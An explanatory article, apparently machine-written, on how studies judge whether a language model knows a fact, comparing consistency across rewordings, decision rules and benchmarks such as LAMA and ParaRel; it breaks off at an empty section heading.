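# Agreement across rewordings as evidence that a language model knows a fact

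## Why is one right answer not enough to show that a model knows a fact?

People now use language models, which are programs that continue or complete text, to look up facts. To find out which facts a model knows, researchers ask it questions and compare its replies with reference answers, which the test's makers hold to be true. Researchers found early on that the same model can answer one phrasing of a question correctly and another incorrectly. In many studies, they therefore ask for the same fact in several rewordings, or paraphrases, and check whether the answers keep the same meaning. There is less consensus on what this agreement proves.

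Take the fact that the poet Dante was born in Florence. A tester can ask for it in at least four formats:

- an open question: "Where was Dante born?"
- a sentence to complete: "Dante was born in ___."
- multiple choice: "Dante was born in (a) Rome, (b) Naples, (c) Florence, (d) Milan."
- the reverse question, which runs from the place back to the person: "Which poet was born in Florence in 1265?"

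If the model correctly picks (c), that is weak evidence that it knows the fact, because a program choosing letters at random would do the same one time in four. Luck matters less for the open question, where thousands of place names are possible answers, but there the wording can give the answer away. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, describe a quiz contestant who guesses people's native languages from their names. The contestant correctly answers "French" for the actor Jean Marais, but "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT, a gap-filling model from 2018, gave the same two answers.

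Poerner and colleagues tested how much such cues mattered by deleting questions from LAMA, an early test of factual knowledge, in which a name pointed to the answer ("Fiat Multipla is produced by ___"). The smaller version of BERT fell from 29.2% correct to 20.2%. A model may well know who makes the Fiat Multipla, so the drop doesn't prove that every deleted answer was a guess. But a right answer to that question doesn't show whether the model knew the fact or guessed it from the name.

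A right answer can also be a favourite guess, the answer a model tends to give to a type of question when it has no information about the specific case. If a model says "Florence" for any medieval Italian poet, it will be right about Dante. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) reports that for more than half of the types of fact tested, a model's ranking of answers correlated above 0.6 with its ranking when the subject's name was missing. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports that always giving the favourite takes advantage of the uneven distribution of answers in LAMA. A model can also guess the answer to the reverse question, because "Dante" is likely to be right whenever a question mentions poets and Florence.

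### How a model arrives at an answer

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the score of token $w$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. If an answer has several tokens, the model computes each token's probability given the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these probabilities.

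The simplest way to turn probabilities into an answer is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A given wording then produces the same answer however often the tester repeats it. Sampling instead draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities.

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced LAMA, includes an example in which the larger BERT completes "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". The reference answer is Florence. Rome and Florence each had a log probability of −1.8, or about 17%, and Naples had −1.9, or about 15%. Rome ranked first by a margin too small to show at one decimal place. Greedy decoding would therefore give the wrong answer every time. Sampling would give the right answer in roughly one run out of six, and a tester who asked only once and got Florence would conclude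 that the model knew the fact.

Temperature controls how often sampling picks something other than the top answer. For "Adolphe Adam died in ___", BERT gave Paris a log probability of −0.5 and London −3.5, which makes Paris about 20 times as probable. At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio would rise to about 400, and at a temperature of 2 it would shrink to about 4.5. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. For Conti, the top answers are so close in probability that they would stay nearly tied at any ordinary temperature.

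### Agreement across samples, rewordings and formats

Studies often use "consistency" for three different things. Agreement across samples means the model gives answers with the same meaning when a tester repeats one wording with random sampling. Agreement across rewordings means its answers keep the same meaning when the wording changes. Agreement across formats means its answers keep the same meaning when the format changes, for example from an open question to a multiple-choice one.

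A model can give the same answer every time it sees one wording of a question and still give a different answer when the wording changes. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Adriaan Pauw, whose reference birthplace is Amsterdam. The larger BERT completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with Madagascar, and "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg. Greedy decoding always produces the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the first wording would return Amsterdam every time and add no information.

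Disagreement across formats is harder to interpret because formats differ in difficulty as well as wording. A list of four cities includes the right answer, while an open question requires the model to produce it. People, too, recognise names they can't recall. If a model picks Florence from the list but writes "Rome" without it, a tester might conclude that the model half-knows the fact, or that it made a lucky guess from the list.

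### One sentence per fact: LAMA

Petroni and colleagues published LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) to find out how far language models could replace databases of facts. They stored each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born-in, Florence. For each relation taken from such databases, they wrote one sentence with a gap for the object. They also turned a few hundred ordinary questions into gap sentences, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". They defined a model as knowing a fact if it can correctly fill the gap in a sentence that expresses the fact. They accepted only single-token answers from a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens.

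In the largest part of the test, with 41 relations from Wikidata (the database behind Wikipedia), the larger BERT ranked the reference answer first for 32.3% of facts, averaged over relations. A program that always gave the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. On one-to-one relations such as capital-of, BERT scored 74.5%. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT might have answered correctly just by learning which names occur together.

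They knew that wording mattered because, for some relations, they had found that some sentences worked better than others. They argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows, and that a conventional database also depends on wording. If it stores a fact under "works-for" and the user asks for "is-working-for", it returns nothing. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, built on the lower-bound idea by searching automatically for prompts that worked better than the hand-written ones, which raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%.

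The argument that a single wording gives a lower bound on what a model knows assumes that every right answer reflects knowledge. But a model can also answer correctly through a lucky guess, a cue in the prompt, or an answer it tends to favour. A single wording can therefore overstate what the model knows as well as understate it, and searching for the highest-scoring prompt could make the overstatement worse.

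Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, showed that adding one word before a question can change a model's right answer to a wrong one. The larger BERT model completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". They repeated the test on LAMA questions that the model had answered correctly, each time adding a wrong answer that it had ranked fairly high. The model lost 59.9% of its right answers for the many-to-one relations from Wikidata, compared with 22.1% when the added word was chosen at random. Adding a distractor isn't strictly a rewording, and a leading question can also mislead a person who knows the answer, though this one probably wouldn't. Kassner and Schütze also pointed out that LAMA didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, so a model with no information still had to produce a word, and its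 informed guesses looked much like its random ones.

### Several sentences per fact: ParaRel

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel to test models on each fact with more than one wording. It contains 328 paraphrased sentences for 38 of LAMA's relations, with between 2 and 20 per relation. For each relation, they started with LAMA's sentence, kept the correct paraphrases from the set that Jiang and colleagues had generated, took more from Wikipedia and wrote the rest themselves. Graduate students then judged a sample of sentence pairs and accepted 95.5% as paraphrases. The models had to choose from a list of the possible objects for each relation, which made the task easier than LAMA's.

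ParaRel's measure of consistency works on pairs. With $n$ wordings for a fact there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of wordings, and the score for that fact is the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer twice. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, write the score for a whole relation in a form equivalent to this:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}\left[f(t_i^d)=f(t_j^d)\right]$$

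$D$ is the set of facts for the relation, $t_i^d$ is the $i$-th wording filled in for fact $d$, and $f$ is the model's top answer. The bracketed term is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise. The last step is to average over relations.

Suppose a tester asks for Dante's birthplace in four wordings: "Dante was born in ___", "Dante is originally from ___", "Dante is native to ___" and "The birthplace of Dante is ___". Four wordings make six pairs. If three answers are Florence and one is Rome, the three pairs of Florence answers match and the three pairs that include Rome don't. The score is 3/6, or 50%, although three quarters of the answers are right.

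| Answers to the four wordings | Matching pairs (of 6) | Consistency | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence, Florence, Florence, Florence | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Florence, Florence, Florence, Rome | 3 | 50% | 3 |
| Florence, Florence, Rome, Rome | 2 | 33% | 2 |
| Florence, Rome, Naples, Milan | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Rome, Rome, Rome, Rome | 6 | 100% | 0 |

The consistency score doesn't depend on the reference answer, so a model that answers Rome four times scores as well as one that answers Florence four times. Elazar and colleagues intended this and measured correctness separately. They also scored consistency only on the 31 relations that allow a single right object, because for a relation like shares-border-with, a model can name two different countries and be right both times.

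They tested BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The larger BERT had the highest consistency, at 61.1%, so it changed its answer in nearly two pairs out of five. The smaller versions of RoBERTa and ALBERT scored 52.1% and 49.8%. Consistency also varied widely between relations; for the larger BERT, it was 92% on capital-of and 44% on owned-by. Even when two wordings shared their main words and grammatical structure and differed only in things like tense or word order, this model gave the same answer in just 78.7% of pairs.

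How many facts the larger BERT appeared to know depended on which wordings were used and how many it had to get right. It gave the reference answer for 48.1% of facts under LAMA's original sentence. It was right under every wording tested for 29.5% of facts, and under at least one wording for 65.7%.

Elazar and colleagues also split the facts by whether the larger BERT had been right under at least one wording. Consistency was 65.2% for facts it had got right at least once and 48.1% for the rest, so agreement and correctness do go together to some degree. The first group is bound to include lucky guesses, because a model gets many tries at a short list of answers. A model that picked at random among five continents, afresh for each of nine wordings, would name the right continent at least once for 87% of places. Such guesses probably lower the agreement in that group and make the gap look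 smaller than it is. But even on facts that BERT never got right, almost half of the pairs of wordings produced the same answer. For example, it named Microsoft, not Yahoo, as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three wordings.

For comparison, Elazar and colleagues included a program that always gives the most common object for the relation, whatever the subject. It is 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate without knowing any particular case. Because its answer never changes, it passes even the strict-looking all-wordings rule on 23.1% of facts, slightly more than the larger RoBERTa, which passed on 22.5%.

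Training can also increase agreement. Elazar and colleagues trained the smaller BERT further, rewarding it for matching answers while continuing its usual gap-filling exercise. On relations outside the training set, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the gap-filling exercise, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

### More languages, larger models

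Fierro and Søgaard machine-translated ParaRel into 45 more languages, and native speakers checked samples in 11 languages. The two multilingual models they tested, mBERT and XLM-R, had an average consistency of 43%, compared with a little over 50% for mBERT in English. mBERT's consistency in Japanese was relatively high, at 52%, but it fell to 10% when they counted only pairs that were correct as well as matching, partly because the model repeated one frequent wrong token. They also found that English BERT, over all wordings, was right 39% of the time when the sentence ended with a full stop and 32% of the time when it didn't.

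Some of the disagreement that ParaRel recorded came from flaws in the test. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) removed subjects that appeared twice with different objects, such as a games console listed as a product of both Sony and Nintendo. This left 30 relations and 21,830 facts. They kept other flaws in and measured their effect. Consistency was lower when the wording was unidiomatic ("died at Edinburgh") and when the answer list held both Glasgow and Scotland, so that a model could switch from one to the other without really contradicting itself.

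They used the corrected set to test LLaMA, a family of general-purpose models from 2023, and Atlas, a much smaller model that looks up text (here, from Wikipedia) before it answers.

| Model | Consistency | Right under LAMA's wording | Right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 71% | 75% | 43% |
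| Atlas, smaller version | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| Atlas, larger version | 77% | 81% | 47% |

LLaMA's consistency rose by only about one percentage point each time the model's size doubled. Retrieving relevant text helped more. When Hagström and colleagues gave the smaller Atlas model the same relevant passages for every wording of a question, its consistency rose from 74% to 79%, while its accuracy stayed at 80%. Even with identical evidence, it changed its answer in about a fifth of the pairs of wordings. The researchers caution that fill-in-the-blank sentences suit BERT better than LLaMA, and that none of the models had a way to express doubt.

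Much stronger systems have replaced all of these models, and the percentages are no guide to how often a current model changes its answer. But two questions remain. The largest LLaMA got about 75% of the facts right when asked in LAMA's words, and about 43% when it had to be right in every wording. Did it know the facts it got right in LAMA's words but wrong in another wording? If it did, agreement across rewordings can't be necessary for knowledge, and a test that requires it will miss things a model knows. The second question is whether agreement is ever sufficient, even when the answer is right, since a program that gives the same answer to everything can agree with itself perfectly while knowing nothing about the fact in question.

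## What rules have studies used to decide that a model knows a fact?

When LLaMA got a fact right in one wording and wrong in another, whether it knew the fact depends on how a study defines knowing. Studies have repeatedly used four rules. Three compare the model's answers with a reference answer and differ only in how they combine results across wordings. The fourth checks whether the answers match each other, regardless of whether they are correct.

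### Four rules in one notation

Let $Q$ be the set of wordings that a tester uses for one fact. For each wording $q$, let $g(q)$ be the share of the model's answers that match the reference answer, and let $t$ be a threshold between 0 and 1. Under the all-wordings rule, the model knows the fact if even its worst wording reaches the threshold:

$$\min_{q \in Q} g(q) \ge t$$

Under the any-wording rule, it is enough if the best wording does:

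$$\max_{q \in Q} g(q) \ge t$$

The average rule takes the mean over the wordings:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} g(q) \ge t$$

The agreement rule drops the reference answer. If $h(a,q)$ is the share of answers to wording $q$ that mean $a$, the fact passes when some answer, right or wrong, is common enough over all the wordings:

$$\max_{a}\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} h(a,q) \ge t$$

This rule is the same as the average rule, except that it uses the model's most frequent answer instead of the reference answer, so a false answer can satisfy it as easily as a true one.

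The average score across wordings lies between the worst and best scores, so at any shared threshold, a fact that passes the all-wordings rule also passes the average rule, and a fact that passes the average rule also passes the any-wording rule. With greedy decoding, $g(q)$ is either 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect the all-wordings and any-wording rules.

Elazar and colleagues scored BERT under two rules, one requiring a correct answer for every wording of a fact and the other for at least one. They used the any-wording score to measure how much of the knowledge a model "has". They concluded that many of the facts in their test weren't stored in the models at all, because the models got them wrong in every wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call the all-wordings score "reliable capability" and the any-wording score "maximum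 capability".

Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, defend the lenient choice. They argue that one reasonable wording with a high probability is enough to show that a model knows a fact in some form. They regard robustness to phrasing, which an average across wordings would measure, as a separate matter. Their method rewords the options in multiple-choice tests and scores each option by its most probable wording.

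To show that ordinary scoring can mislead, Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both had seen the same facts. On a set of school science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Replacing only the right option with its most probable rewording raised the English model's accuracy by about 8 points, and doing the same only for the wrong options lowered it by about 12. The researchers therefore use the most probable wording of every option before comparing them. The plain any-wording rule has no similar safeguard, because it gives the right answer many chances to appear and ignores how often a wrong answer appeared instead.

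### One fact under all four rules

Suppose a tester asks for Dante's birthplace in five wordings, with eight samples each. The model answers Florence 8, 8, 7, 3 and 8 times, and its six other answers are all Rome. With a threshold of 0.5, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All-wordings | 3/8 = 0.375 | Fails |
| Average | 34/40 = 0.85 | Passes |
| Any-wording | 8/8 = 1 | Passes |
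| Agreement | 34/40 = 0.85 | Passes |

With a threshold of 0.9, the fact would fail under the average and agreement rules too, and with a threshold of 0.35 it would pass under all four. Its failure under the all-wordings rule could also be due to chance, since eight samples are few. A wording that draws the right answer 60% of the time in the long run would still get three or fewer right out of eight in about one test in six.

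Now suppose the counts are swapped, so the model answers Rome 34 times and Florence six times. The agreement score is still 0.85, but the average falls to 0.15 and the worst wording to 0. The any-wording rule still counts the fact as known because the model answered Florence five times out of eight for one wording, even though a user who asked about Dante would get the answer Rome 85% of the time.

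### Why the number of wordings matters

Adding wordings makes the all-wordings rule harder to pass and the any-wording rule easier. Suppose a model gives one answer per wording, and each answer is independent of the others. If it has a 95% chance of answering correctly under each wording, the probability that it answers all $n$ correctly is $0.95^n$. If it has a 3% chance of guessing correctly under each wording, the probability of at least one correct guess is $1 - 0.97^n$.

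| Number of wordings | No error, at 95% each | At least one lucky hit, at 3% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3% |
| 5 | 77% | 14% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 50 | 8% | 78% |

With ten wordings, a rule that requires a correct answer to every wording would miss 40% of the facts that the model gets right about 95% of the time. A rule that requires only one correct answer would credit the model with a quarter of the facts that it gets right about 3% of the time. The average score stays near 95% for the first group and 3% for the second, and more wordings make it more precise.

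Real wordings aren't this independent. ParaRel averages between eight and nine wordings per relation. If the larger BERT had had an independent 48% chance of being right under every wording of every fact, it would have been right under all of them for about 0.2% of facts and under at least one for more than 99%. The actual figures were 29.5% and 65.7%. Some facts are much easier than others for a model, and a model tends to get similar wordings right or wrong together. The table therefore shows the correct direction of change but exaggerates how fast the results move.

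Luck also matters more when the answer is easier to guess. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the any-wording rule to test whether small language models understand unusual names for household objects, such as "bath tissue spindle" for a toilet paper hanger. The models picked from a list of 82 object types, and a name counted as a lasting failure only if a model was wrong under all five prompt templates. Random guessing would give at least one correct answer in five tries about 6% of the time, compared with 76% if there were only four options.

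### Searching for the best wording

If one good wording is enough, a tester should look for the best one. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They sort facts by the probability that a model gives the right answer to a wording, with a threshold $\epsilon$ that is above 0.5 and at most 1:

- Prompt-agnostic knowledge: the probability is above $\epsilon$ for every wording.
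- Prompt-sensitive knowledge: the probability is above $\epsilon$ for some wordings but not for others.
- Unanswerable knowledge: the probability is below $\epsilon$ for every wording.

A fact lies inside a model's "knowledge boundary" if it is either prompt-agnostic or prompt-sensitive, so one successful wording is enough. With a threshold above one half, the right answer has to be more probable than all other answers together, so BERT's 17% for Florence as Conti's birthplace wouldn't count. Read literally, the definition also requires every accepted form of the answer to pass the threshold, and two different spellings usually can't both have more than half of the probability. But Yin and colleagues accept any one of the forms in their formulation of the search.

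Their set of wordings includes every possible way to ask for the fact, so nobody can test it in full. They search it instead, with a method they call PGDC (projected gradient descent with constraints):

1. Start from an ordinary wording and convert its tokens into embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents tokens.
2. Compute a penalty for the current prompt $X$, given the right answer $A$ and the original question $q_0$: $\Phi(X) = L(X,A) + \lambda_1 R(X,q_0) + \lambda_2\,\delta(X)$. The term $L$ is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. $R$ grows as the model's internal representation of the prompt moves away from that of the original question. $\delta$ grows as the embeddings move away from those of real tokens.
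3. Shift the embeddings slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty.
4. Wherever an embedding has come close enough to that of a real token, replace it with that token.
5. Repeat, for up to 25 rounds.

The search requires access to the model's internals and advance knowledge of the right answer. A search that keeps adjusting a prompt until the model outputs "Florence" might produce a prompt that supplies the answer instead of testing whether the model knew it.

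Yin and colleagues tested whether the search could make a model produce false claims, such as that Adobe created IBM Connections, as easily as true ones. If it could, its successes would not show that the model knows a fact. For comparison, they ran *AutoPrompt*, an earlier search method that adds trigger tokens to the question without restricting their meaning.

| Model | True facts: one wording | True facts: any of ParaRel's wordings | True facts: PGDC | False facts: PGDC | False facts: AutoPrompt |
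|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9.3% | 18.2% | 47.7% | 2.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-J | 23.2% | 40.8% | 56.0% | 4.8% | 85.7% |
| LLaMA2 (7 billion parameters) | 34.4% | 54.8% | 71.4% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 34.2% | 55.0% | 69.6% | 3.5% | 33.1% |

*AutoPrompt* (2020) treats what prompting elicits as a lower bound on what a model knows. By that rule, LLaMA2 would know 88% of a list of false statements, because prompting can elicit them. PGDC does far better on this test with false statements, and for LLaMA2 it elicited about as many as ordinary rewordings did (3.4% against 3.3%). It also elicited many more true facts than ordinary rewordings, although for Vicuna, putting four solved examples before the question worked about as well.

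This control is only partly reassuring, because a model that has learned that IBM made IBM Connections is harder to steer to the false answer. Yin and colleagues also used questions about invented species, and PGDC elicited none of the answers, but nobody could guess an answer like "8.1 cm". Neither control shows how often the search would extract a true, guessable fact that the model doesn't know. One of the search's successes may be such a case. The model failed to complete "Isatis tinctoria is a source of ___" with "indigo", but succeeded after the search changed the prompt to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye". Yin and colleagues describe this as leaving room for the model to reason, but the new prompt also reveals that the answer is a dye, and indigo is one of the first dyes anyone would guess.

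Three students compared 200 of the prompts found by the search with the original questions. They judged that the prompts kept the original meaning in 80.5% of cases for GPT-2 and in 83% to 86% for the other models, so roughly one in six did not. Yin and colleagues also used the search on a set of exam questions that they had converted into sentences to complete. Oddly, GPT-2, the smallest and oldest model, "knew" 29% of the answers about human ageing, three times as many as any of the four larger models.

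Asking for a true-or-false verdict worked even less well. LLaMA2 accepted 44% of the true statements in ParaRel under at least one wording, and 36% of the false ones in the control set. Yin and colleagues attributed this to the model's preference for answering "true", which is another case of a model favouring one guess whatever it is asked.

### Tested wordings and possible wordings

A survey from the same year, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), separates two things that Yin and colleagues had treated as one: the set of all possible wordings, $Q_k$, and the smaller set that somebody has actually tested, $\hat{Q}_k$. It draws three boundaries, each inside the next:

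- The outward boundary contains the facts that the model gets right under every tested wording.
- The parametric boundary contains the facts that the model stores in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so that at least one possible wording would bring them out.
- The universal boundary contains everything that humans know and can put into questions and answers.

The boundaries divide facts into four types. Prompt-agnostic known facts lie inside the outward boundary. Prompt-sensitive known facts are those the model gets wrong under at least one tested wording but right under at least one possible wording. Model-specific unknown facts are known to humans but not to this model, and model-agnostic unknown facts are known to nobody.

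Because a test uses only some of the possible wordings, it can show that a fact fails under one of them but can't show that it holds under all of them. One success that wasn't luck shows that the model stores the fact, but no number of failures can show that it doesn't. The survey accepts this limitation for the outward boundary, which it calls an approximation. A fact can therefore move from "prompt-agnostic" to "prompt-sensitive" because a tester wrote one more question, even though the model hasn't changed.

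The survey's formal definition counts a fact as prompt-sensitive knowledge if at least one possible wording raises the probability of the right answer above the threshold, even if that wording contains hints. Under that definition, the fact about Isatis tinctoria and indigo would count as known.

### Agreement without a reference answer

In January 2026, Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, proposed a measure of agreement across rewordings that they call semantic stability. A tester writes $k$ rewordings of a question, gets one answer to each by greedy decoding, and computes the share of answers that equal the most common one:

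$$PC@k = \frac{\text{number of times the most common answer appears}}{k}$$

Semantic stability is the share of answers that match the most common one, averaged over all questions. It uses the same score as the agreement rule, with one answer per wording. It tends to be higher than ParaRel's pairwise score. If three wordings produce Florence and one produces Rome, semantic stability is 75% and the pairwise score is 50%. It also can't fall to zero, because even if ten answers all differ, the score is 10%.

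Flouro and Chadwick, who work at SparseTech, a company that developed a method for compressing language models, used the measure to study the effects of compression. Their test model, Qwen3-0.6B, is very small. Its semantic stability rose from 23.8% to 55.9% when they removed about a third of its parameters, and was 46.4% when they removed 46%. They conclude that compression can remove redundant internal pathways that cause a model to answer equivalent questions differently.

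Their more detailed results don't support such a large improvement. They used ten rewordings for each of 50 arithmetic problems and 50 factual questions. On arithmetic, stability rose only from 29.6% to 31.6%, and they note that the uncompressed model had given its answers in different formats, so some of its disagreement was about form. On factual questions, stability fell from 44.0% to 23.2%. They attribute the fall to the compressed model settling on stable wrong answers, but a model that settles on one answer should score higher on this measure, whether or not the answer is right.

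One of Flouro and Chadwick's examples shows a model settling on a false answer. Asked for the largest planet in ten wordings, the original model gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, and no answer came up more than twice. The compressed model answered "the largest planet is the sun" six times. This raised the agreement score from 0.2 to 0.6, enough to pass the agreement rule with a threshold of 0.5. Flouro and Chadwick rightly warn against using stability without a measure of accuracy. They also reserve the word "hallucination" for answers that change with the wording, so by their definition the sun answer is an error but not a hallucination. Most other researchers use the word for false answers generally, and this difference can make comparisons between studies misleading.

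### What a tester has to settle first

All four rules rest on assumptions that each take work to satisfy: that the wordings express the same question, that someone can tell whether two answers match, and that every reply is an answer.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) counts questions as equivalent only if they have the same truth conditions and add no sub-questions. By this rule, "Where was Dante born?" is equivalent to "What is Dante's birthplace?" but not to "In which Tuscan city was Dante born?", which contains a hint. Researchers usually check equivalence by asking people. When Elazar and colleagues had students judge ParaRel's sentences, they mixed in 61 pairs that weren't paraphrases, and the students judged 98.3% of these correctly. Without such pairs, someone who answered "same meaning" every time would look like a perfect judge.

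Larger studies use software to check the rewordings. Faghih and colleagues had one language model compare each rewording with the original, and a second check that each question implied the other. People then agreed with the result for 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. This agreement rate is good for a single pair, but errors add up over a set of rewordings, as lucky hits do. If 5% of rewordings change the question, and the errors are independent, about 40% of sets of ten contain at least one faulty wording. If the model gives a different answer to that wording, the all-wordings rule counts it as the model's failure.

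The way a study scores answers can distort its results even more. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same but used 12 versions of the instructions around them, changing, for example, whether the options had letters or numbers. On one science test, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities of the options. When another language model instead judged whether the written answers matched the reference, the standard deviation across the 12 versions fell from 0.28 to 0.005, so most of the apparent sensitivity had come from the scoring.

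Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73% of the questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 versions. That 73% includes questions the model got wrong every time, so it measures how consistent the model is, not how much it knows. Because every version contained the same question, the study can't show how models react when the question itself changes.

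When a language model grades the answers, the wording of its instructions can also affect the result. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how judging instructions meant to be equivalent lead to systematically different verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026), an 880-item test that pairs differently worded instructions, adds that a judge's verdict can also change when the instruction stays the same. To measure the effect of wording, a tester has to subtract that noise first. The tester also has to choose what counts as a match in some cases, such as whether Florence and Italy are the same birthplace.

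How a tester counts refusals can by itself decide whether a fact passes. One wording in the earlier example drew "Florence" in three of eight replies and "Rome" in the other five. If those five had been "I'm not sure" instead, counting them as wrong would make $g(q)$ 3/8, and the fact would fail the all-wordings rule. Leaving them out would make $g(q)$ 3/3, and the fact would pass. Counting refusals as wrong will make a model that admits doubt look less knowledgeable than one that guesses, and leaving them out will make it look more knowledgeable.

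It is safer to record wrong answers and non-answers separately. Faghih and colleagues grade replies to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) requires the model to fill in separate fields for its answer, its confidence, whether it abstains, and whether the reply is a direct answer, uncertain or a refusal. *Know2Guess* (2026) also runs its items with prompts that force an answer, because a single prompt does not separate what a model has stored from how it follows instructions. An answer that appears only when forced may be a fact the model had but did not give, or it may be a guess.

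### Searching for wordings that break right answers

Yin and colleagues searched for wordings that make a model succeed. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a model to search for wordings that make it fail. They started with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and about 7,000 factual questions that this model answered correctly. The training had two stages:

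1. The model wrote several rewordings of each question. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, checked whether each one kept the meaning, and those that didn't earned nothing. The others earned more the more they differed from each other.
2. The question-answering model then answered the rewordings. A rewording now earned a reward only if it also spoiled the answer, with one extra point for an answer that was only roughly right and two for one that was wrong.

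To test other models, Yu and colleagues took the questions that each model had answered correctly in their original form. They counted how often one rewording led to a wrong answer, and how often at least one of five did. GPT-5 was the most robust of the eight models tested. On SimpleQuestions, a large set of short factual questions, it gave a wrong answer to one rewording for 9.9% of the questions and to at least one of five for 26.0%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 36.8% and 73.7%. If GPT-5's failures had been independent, it would have failed at least one of five rewordings for about 41% of the questions. The 26.0% figure is lower because the same questions tended to fail repeatedly, as one would expect if some of the original right answers had been unreliable or lucky.

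The results also depend on who writes the rewordings. Yu and colleagues had four models each write eight rewordings per question, kept those that preserved the meaning, and scored Qwen3-8B under three of the rules:

| Who wrote the rewordings | Test | Right under every wording | Average | Right under any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | PopQA | 3.8% | 14.3% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | PopQA | 6.1% | 15.9% | 26.5% |
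| Qwen2.5-32B | PopQA | 7.9% | 16.7% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | PopQA | 9.2% | 17.1% | 24.5% |
| Hallucination-R1 | SimpleQuestions | 6.1% | 21.2% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SimpleQuestions | 5.7% | 21.6% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | SimpleQuestions | 6.3% | 22.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQuestions | 10.8% | 24.5% | 40.8% |

Qwen3-8B tends to write rewordings that nearly copy the original question. With these rewordings, the tested model counts as knowing 9.2% of the facts in PopQA, another set of factual questions, under the all-wordings rule. With Hallucination-R1's rewordings, the same model counts as knowing 3.8%. The average score changes by less than three points, and the any-wording score hardly changes. So when a study reports only the all-wordings figure, its result depends partly on how hard someone tried to find rewordings that make the model answer wrongly.

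A model can write hard rewordings without special training. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one rewording per question, DeepSeek-V3 turned 50.8% of Qwen's right answers wrong, compared with 45.5% for Hallucination-R1, which had the same instructions but was also trained for the task. With five tries, the two were nearly level. The instructions suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, so most users wouldn't type these questions, and some would confuse a person who knew the answer.

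Some of the answers that became wrong after a rewording probably aren't failures of the model. DeepSeek-V3 rated 87% of Hallucination-R1's rewordings on TruthfulQA as equivalent, and human raters accepted 83% in a smaller sample. A rewording that changes the question's meaning is more likely to get an answer marked wrong, so faulty rewordings are likely to be more common among those that changed a right answer to a wrong one. Yu and colleagues also list a reply of "unknown" among their examples of factual errors, although that reply states nothing false.

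Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on Hallucination-R1's rewordings, each paired with its reference answer. On SimpleQuestions, the share of facts the model knew by the all-wordings rule (right under every rewording) rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it knew by the any-wording rule (right under at least one) fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. They think the model mostly became more consistent on facts it could already get right.

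## How many facts does a model know under each rule?

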